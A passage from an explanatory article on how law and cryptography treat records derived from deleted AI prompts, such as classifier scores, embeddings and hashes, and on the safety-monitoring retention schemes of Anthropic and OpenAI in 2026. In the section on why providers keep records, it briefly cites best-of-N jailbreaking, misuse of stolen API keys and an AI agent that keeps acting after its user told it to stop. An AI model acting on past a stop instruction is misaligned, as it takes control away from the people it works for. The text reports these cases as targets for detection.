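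The clinic must also remove any other unique identifying code, with one exception. It may attach a code to re-identify the record later, but only if the code isn't derived from information about the patient. A random number qualifies, but a hash of "Can Adeyemi, Ruth, born 14/03/1962, take lithium?" doesn't, however strong the hash function. An embedding of the question would probably fail for the same reason.

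The other method is for a statistical expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small. Guidance from the US health department allows an expert to approve values made with a cryptographic hash function, provided that nobody discloses the key. A keyed hash that fails the first method can therefore pass the second.

HIPAA gives patients no general right to have their records erased, and an AI provider that signs a HIPAA contract may still retain data. OpenAI, for example, lets customers who have signed its healthcare addendum send patient data under some arrangements in which it retains the data.

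California comes closest to the European approach. Its consumer privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to profile someone, for example their behaviour or psychological trends. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see such inferences even when the business generated them internally. Since 2025, personal information under the law can also exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. This wording might well cover embeddings.

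The right to delete is narrower. It covers information that a business has collected "from" the consumer, and a business doesn't collect its own classifier's score from anyone. The business can also keep information that it reasonably needs for security. A Californian may therefore be able to see their self-harm score but not to make the provider delete it.

### Laws that require providers to keep data

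US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible once they know about it. They must then preserve the contents of the report for a year, which Congress raised from 90 days in 2024. They must also preserve other reasonably accessible data or files that may provide context about the reported material or person, which could easily include a classifier score or a hash match.

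OpenAI cites the reporting duty to explain why it keeps flagged images even under zero data retention (ZDR). But it keeps an image for human review when a classifier detects *potential* abuse material, and that flag alone probably doesn't give the company the knowledge that triggers the duty. OpenAI will therefore keep some wrongly flagged images until a reviewer looks at them. If it deleted flagged images immediately, it could destroy evidence of a crime before anyone had checked it.

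Courts can also override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted or that privacy laws required it to delete. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers because it never had their data.

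Such an order complicates erasure requests from European users. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure when a legal obligation requires it to keep the data, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. OpenAI would have to rely on the separate exception for legal claims.

### Could an order cover scores and hashes?

The 2025 order concerned output logs, and a self-harm score would have given the publishers no evidence of copying. A differently worded order could cover scores. Federal court rules let parties demand almost any electronically stored information, including data that the holder must first translate into a usable form. The main limits are that the information must be relevant and the burden proportionate.

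Embeddings or phrase hashes of ChatGPT's answers would have been relevant in the publishers' case because, if the text had been deleted, the publishers could have computed the same kind of fingerprints for their articles and looked for matches. Scores matter most in cases about what a company knew. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

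Under the Stored Communications Act, police and prosecutors can require a covered provider to preserve existing records for 90 days without a judge's approval, and can renew the request once, while they seek a court order or warrant. The Act protects the contents of communications more strongly than other records, and defines contents to include information about a message's meaning. A self-harm label arguably counts as contents, though it is unsettled how far the Act applies to conversations with an AI model.

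An order normally covers only records that exist, so a provider that never stores scores has little to hand over. In one exception, a federal court in California in 2007 ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to start keeping server data that it had held only briefly in memory.

ZDR gives incomplete protection for the same reason, since a court could order OpenAI to preserve the safety labels that remain. It is also unclear whether a court could reach prompts stored on a customer's own servers for OpenAI's newer monitoring system. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company has addressed this question. In a suit against OpenAI, the answer would depend on whether OpenAI had enough control over the stored prompts. The publishers could also subpoena the customer directly.

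### Three records compared

| Record | Personal data in the EU? | Can the person demand erasure there? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm score on a named account | Yes, and probably health data | Yes, unless the provider still has a strong reason to keep it |
| Embedding held by a vendor without the encoder | Yes if the vendor works for the app; otherwise it depends | Usually through the app |
| Keyed hash after the key is destroyed | Yes beside an account number; probably not alone | Only if it is still personal data |

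The score is the simplest case, because the account already identifies the user. If the score came through the counselling app, the user would normally send an erasure request to the app, because the app decides why it processes their messages. But a provider that uses the score to enforce its own rules is probably responsible for that use itself, so the user could send it a request too. If a written rationale mentioned "the user's sister", she would also have rights over it, because anyone who knew the user's name could probably work out who she was.

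Suppose the app pays a vendor to store its embeddings but never gives the vendor the encoder. In the EDPB's view, the vendor still has to treat the embeddings as personal data because the app can identify its users. The vendor would have to delete them on the app's instructions.

A vendor that received the vectors for its own research would judge from its own position whether they were anonymous. Even without the encoder, it might recover the subject of a text, or some of the wording, but it could do so without identifying the author. "My sister has stopped taking her lithium" names nobody, so an embedding of it could be anonymous for the vendor even if the vendor could recover the sentence, provided that it came without an account number or an exact time. An embedding of a sentence that contained a full name would be much harder to defend as anonymous.

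Regulators prefer a keyed hash to a plain one. *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, by the law firm Stibbe, describes keyed codes as the stronger form of pseudonymisation. While the key exists, the hash of a prompt is still personal data for a provider that can link it to a user. Even if the provider stored no account number, a user could send the original text, and the provider could compute its hash, find the record and erase it.

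Destroying every copy of the key ends that, but it doesn't automatically make the hash anonymous. Under the EDPB's pseudonymisation guidelines, the remaining data must also meet the usual test for anonymity. A row with an account number, a time and an unreadable hash still shows that a particular person sent something then. A hash stored alone would probably pass, unless it appeared several times and so linked people who had sent the same text.

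Destroying the key wouldn't exempt a hash of the question about Ruth Adeyemi from HIPAA's rule on derived codes, so the clinic would still need an expert's approval. If the provider destroyed the key when it expected a lawsuit in which the hashes were relevant, a US court could treat that as destroying evidence.

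## What a promise to delete should cover

Privacy law gives people a right to erasure but doesn't specify what state a company's systems should be in afterwards. Cryptographers have tried to define this precisely, and their definitions differ on whether a provider can delete a prompt and still keep something computed from it.

### Deletion without a trace

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) sets the strictest standard. After a deletion, the company and everyone it deals with should be in the state they would have been in if the data had never arrived. The definition is for honest companies that want to check their own systems, since a dishonest one could keep a secret copy.

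It compares two worlds. In the real world, a person Y sends data to a company X and later asks X to delete it, while everyone else, Z, carries on using the service. In the ideal world, Y sends nothing. An examiner sees X's memory and everything Z has seen, and runs any test D that outputs 1 or 0. X complies if

|Pr[D = 1 in the real world] − Pr[D = 1 in the ideal world]| ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small. In other words, no test can tell the two worlds apart.

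Erasing a file can fail this test. If a company stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file may reveal its size and perhaps its owner. A safety log has the same weakness if it numbers its alerts in order, because a missing number shows that the provider deleted an alert. Garg and colleagues recommend "history-independent" storage, whose layout depends only on its current contents.

Suppose a provider deletes the sentence about the sister but keeps the row "self-harm, 0.83". A test that looks for the row outputs 1 in the real world and 0 in the ideal one, which is the largest possible difference. Removing the score from the row doesn't help, because an empty row still shows that someone sent a prompt.

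Garg and colleagues also suggest a looser version, in which the company may remember that it deleted something but not what it was. In this version's ideal world, the user sends a different prompt, so the company may keep an empty row. It may keep a score only if the score would have been the same for any prompt, which would make it useless for safety. Both versions therefore rule out keeping any score that depends on the prompt.

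Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the GDPR, which they read as requiring a company to delete the data but not what it derived from the data. That reading now seems too generous to companies, since a score linked to an identifiable person is itself personal data.

The strict definition also stops the company from showing the data to anyone else, because the examiner sees what Z has seen. Garg and colleagues offer a conditional version for a company that stores its customers' files with a larger one and passes on each deletion request. The smaller company can comply as long as the larger one deletes what it is told to.

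### Weaker definitions

In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) argue that deletion and privacy are separate goals, and that a definition of deletion shouldn't require secrecy. Their definition allows a company to keep information about a person if other people have already seen it.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, think this permits too much. A public bulletin board that records who has read each post could keep a deleted post forever once someone had read it. Godin and Lamontagne's own example avoids this problem because the board keeps no such record, but safety records would often have it. For example, a provider that had already sent the counselling app's developer an alert labelled "self-harm" could keep the label indefinitely.

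Cohen and colleagues propose "deletion-as-control", which lets a company use data freely until the person asks for deletion. After that, the company must be able to explain its state without the person. The check has three steps:

1. Run the real world and record the messages that everyone else sent, the company's final state and the random numbers its software used.
2. Remove the person and replay everyone else's messages, word for word, to the same software.
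3. Look for random numbers that would bring the software to exactly the same state.

The company complies if it can find such numbers and they are about as likely as ordinary ones, meaning within a factor of e^ε, apart from a small probability δ, as in differential privacy.

If Bob copied Alice's post before she deleted it, his copy can stay, because the replay includes Bob's message. Similarly, if the app's developer emailed the provider to ask about a flag, the provider could keep the email. But it would have to delete the row "self-harm, 0.83", because replaying other people's messages would not produce it.

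This definition allows a company to keep statistics with enough random noise that the totals would be about as likely without any one person's data. A provider could therefore keep a noisy weekly count of self-harm prompts and not adjust it when someone asks for deletion. The stored running total would need noise too, because the definition covers the company's internal state as well as what it publishes.

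The same reasoning applies to a safety classifier. If the provider trains it with differential privacy and then deletes the training data, the provider never has to update the classifier to honor deletion requests. Definitions from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples, are stricter. Under them, if everyone in the training data asked for deletion, the model would have to perform about as badly as one trained on no data. Cohen and colleagues don't exempt a classifier trained without differential privacy either.

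Adding noise doesn't help with records of repeat offenders, because it would hide the pattern the provider is looking for. The provider can't meet the strict definition or Cohen and colleagues' weaker one until those records expire, so its promise has to include an expiry date.

### Why providers want to remember

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that they can't protect their most capable models by checking each prompt and then keeping no record of it, because some attacks consist of prompts that look harmless individually. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

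Best-of-N jailbreaking is easy to detect from the last few hundred prompts but very hard to detect from the latest one alone. Similarly, each request made with a company's stolen API key may look normal, and according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. OpenAI gives another example, an AI agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop.

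The basic argument is hard to dispute. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. But the "something" needn't always be the text:

- For best-of-N jailbreaking, fingerprints such as BinaryShield's would probably show that the prompts were variations on each other.
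- For a stolen key, the times, volume and network addresses of the requests might be enough.
- Houze's example is harder. Each question might get a low score in every category, so a table of scores would show nothing. The system would need at least the subject of each question, and a reviewer would probably want the text to tell an attacker from a security engineer.

Neither company's announcement gives figures for how many attacks it missed by checking prompts one at a time, so outsiders can't judge how much the extra retention achieves. Anthropic's willingness to lose business over it is some evidence that the company believes its own argument. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic said it expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success". *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined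 to run its verified tests on one of the models because the rule would have exposed its private test questions.

### Who held the text in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its "Mythos-class" models for 30 days, even for customers with ZDR agreements. Those customers had to turn retention on before they could use the models. Anthropic stores the text for customers who come to it directly, but the text stays with Amazon or Google for those who use Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys. After 30 days the system deletes the text, unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

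The rule still applies by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of 24 November 2026, lists six models, the newest being Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Some customers can temporarily use the Fable models with ZDR, but only for "their own internal business applications" or through certain products built on Claude. A counselling app open to the public probably wouldn't qualify, so if it ran on Fable 5.2, the sentence about the sister would stay on file for at least 30 days.

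OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August and began rolling it out in phases on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide:

1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for closer checking, or the system picks it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure, with a 30-day expiry.
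3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record, but no copy.
4. Automated checks look for patterns across records. If they find one, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert, without the text.

If the customer turns on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the records, but the customer isn't allowed to set its storage to delete them early. A counselling app that promised its users immediate deletion would therefore break that promise whenever the system selected one of their messages, even though the provider kept to its own zero data retention terms.

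OpenAI can also store the text itself in some cases. According to its API guide as of 23 November, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after written notice. Under an arrangement called Private Retention with PSP, it may then store that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own systems, excluded from human review unless the law requires it. This is apparently the option OpenAI described in August as using keys controlled by the customer, though the guide doesn't mention whose keys they are. Under another arrangement, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, but only where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

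Anthropic announced its own scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. It can store the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search a "rolling window" of traffic for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customers must opt in separately to the storage, the keys and the fully automated review, so Anthropic's staff may still review the data of a customer that chooses only the storage.

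The length of that window is unclear. The technology news site The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day requirement would remain. In late November, Anthropic was still saying it would roll out EFS in phases.

| Scheme | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What the provider receives |
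|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft | The company storing it, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The text, which approved staff can read if it is flagged |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | The customer | Shared, if the customer turns on its own keys | Category and severity of alerts, and an index |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | Apparently the customer | Category and severity of alerts |
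| Anthropic's EFS, with every option on | The customer | The customer | Not specified; flags go to the customer |

### Software still has to read the text

Both companies stress that their staff don't need to read the stored text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that this doesn't mean their systems can't read it. Software written by the provider has to decrypt a record to scan it, wherever the record is stored. Customers can hold the encryption keys, but they have to let the scanner use them.

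The provider's model also has to process every prompt to answer it, so these schemes can't hide a prompt from the provider. They limit who can read it later, which still matters if an intruder breaks in, an employee gets curious or a court orders disclosure.

Anthropic's answer is mostly about who controls what. The customer holds the data, sets the access rules and investigates the flags. Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, describes this as keeping custody of the data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

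OpenAI has a more technical answer. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the head of the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, proposes confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there. Together they would typically work like this:

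1. The chip loads the scanner into its protected area and computes a hash of the program.
2. The chip signs the hash with a key built into the hardware.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version.
4. If they match, the key service releases the decryption key to the protected area, and the scanner reads the records there.

This could prevent a curious employee from opening the records, but the customer still has to trust the program. A matching hash shows which scanner is running, not whether it sends out only a category and a severity. Someone outside the provider would have to inspect the code initially and after each update. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals and deciding which parts of the system people have to trust. Appeals are difficult because the provider has no text to review,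 so a customer who disputes an alert may have to hand over the prompts the scheme was meant to protect.

The signal can also reveal specific content, because a classifier can answer almost any yes-or-no question about a text. A provider could add a category such as "mentions an unannounced merger" and learn from each alert that a text mentioned one. Nothing suggests that either company has done this. But customers can't rule it out unless the provider publishes its full list of categories and announces changes in advance.

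When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

### What a promise should state

The table below is inferred from the attacks and legal rules described so far. It isn't an industry standard, and a provider could reasonably choose different periods. The last column covers anyone who can run the classifier, encoder or hash function that made the record, because they can check guesses about the prompt against the record.

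| Artefact | Keep it after deleting the text? | Precision | How long | Whose key | Joined to | Who can run the model or function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Flagged prompts only | One category from a published list | 30 days, or longer for a confirmed violation | Provider's | Account code and date | Safety staff, with each use logged |
| Classifier score | Flagged prompts only | Three or four bands | Same as the label | Provider's | Account code and date | Safety staff, with each use logged |
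| Score for each token | No | None | Until the answer ends | None | Nothing | The live screening system |
| Written rationale | No | A category code instead | Deleted with the text | Same as the text | Same as the text | Safety staff |
| Embedding or fuzzy fingerprint | Only to find reworded attacks | As short as matching allows | 7 days | Secret rotation or key, held by a separate service | A code that changes weekly | The separate service, with limits on searches |
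| Exact text hash | Only to count repeats | Full-length keyed hash | 7 days | Key in a separate device, destroyed when the period ends | A code that changes weekly | That device |
| Image hash | Matches only | PhotoDNA or similar hash, distance and SHA-256 | Until any report or appeal ends | Provider's | Account and date | Image reviewers |
| Activations and key-value caches | For caching only | Full | 24 hours at most | Provider's or customer's | The customer's own cache | The servers that run the model |
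| Trained classifier | Yes | Outsiders see only "blocked" or "allowed" | Until a stated retraining date | Provider's | No list of training examples | The live screening system and a few staff |

Score bands and dates without times are enough to count violations, and they make it harder to confirm a guess about a deleted prompt or match the log with other records.

The seven-day periods follow OpenAI's usual window for repeated high-risk requests. A code that changes weekly lets a provider count violations within each week, but not track someone for a year. The provider would miss attackers who spread their prompts over months. A provider that worries about them could keep a longer record for accounts it has already confirmed as abusive, and disclose this.

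Some of these terms conflict. The detail in an image match that could clear an innocent user also lets anyone who has the file confirm that the user uploaded it. A short retention period protects most people, but it also deletes evidence that could clear someone. The provider could promise never to ban anyone based on a label whose text it has already deleted, which would remove much of the reason for keeping old labels from single, unconfirmed flags.

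A provider can't remove the influence of one person's data from a trained classifier without retraining it or using an unlearning method. If it trained the classifier with differential privacy, it could publish the privacy parameter ε and keep the classifier. Otherwise, it should tell people that deleting a chat won't undo the training and say when the next version will replace the current one.

The promise also needs a default for anything the table leaves out. A provider could write, "We delete your prompt and everything computed from it within 30 days, except the records listed here." The promise would then cover new kinds of record, and the provider would have to announce any exception. The promise should also cover backups and copies held by partners. The provider should explain how it will tell customers, where the law allows, if a court orders it to keep more.

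### Two current policies

The table compares these terms with two policies from late November 2026. One is OpenAI's API guide as it applies to ZDR customers. The other is Anthropic's policy on its most capable models, described in *Covered Models* and an accompanying article on data retention.

| Term | OpenAI, API with ZDR | Anthropic, most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Not kept, apart from potential child-abuse images and the arrangements for particular customers | Kept for at least 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required |
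| Labels and scores | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Precision | Category and severity under PSP, otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| How long | Up to 30 days by default for the logs that may hold them | Not stated |
| Whose key | Customers' own keys cover application data, apparently not abuse logs | Eligible customers can add their own keys for retained data |
| Joined to | Not stated | Not stated |
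| Who can run the classifier | Not stated | Not stated |
| Embeddings and hashes from screening | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Key-value caches | Encrypted, up to 24 hours | Not mentioned |
| Training | Not without the customer's permission | Refers to its general policies |

OpenAI's terms on key-value caches show that a provider can write this kind of promise. They identify the data, where OpenAI stores it and when it expires, although for some models customers can't choose to keep the cache in memory only. The same guide is much less clear about whether ZDR keeps classifier outputs out of the abuse logs. If the logs still include them under ZDR, the usual 30-day limit and its exceptions probably apply.

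Anthropic's policy gives more detail than OpenAI's about who may read a stored conversation, but it covers only the text. Even for the text, *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum, and a customer who wants deletion needs a maximum. The accompanying article is clearer, stating that the system deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless an exception applies.

The gap matters most for customers on Anthropic's temporary ZDR arrangement. Anthropic shouldn't keep their text, but it still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all their traffic, and the ZDR terms let it keep the results for an unstated period. If the counselling app got this arrangement, it could tell its users that Anthropic doesn't store their messages, but it couldn't say when Anthropic would delete a "self-harm" result.

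OpenAI could fix the main problem in its terms by stating whether classifier outputs count as customer content under ZDR, and how long it keeps them if they don't. Anthropic would need to add a retention period for classifier results.
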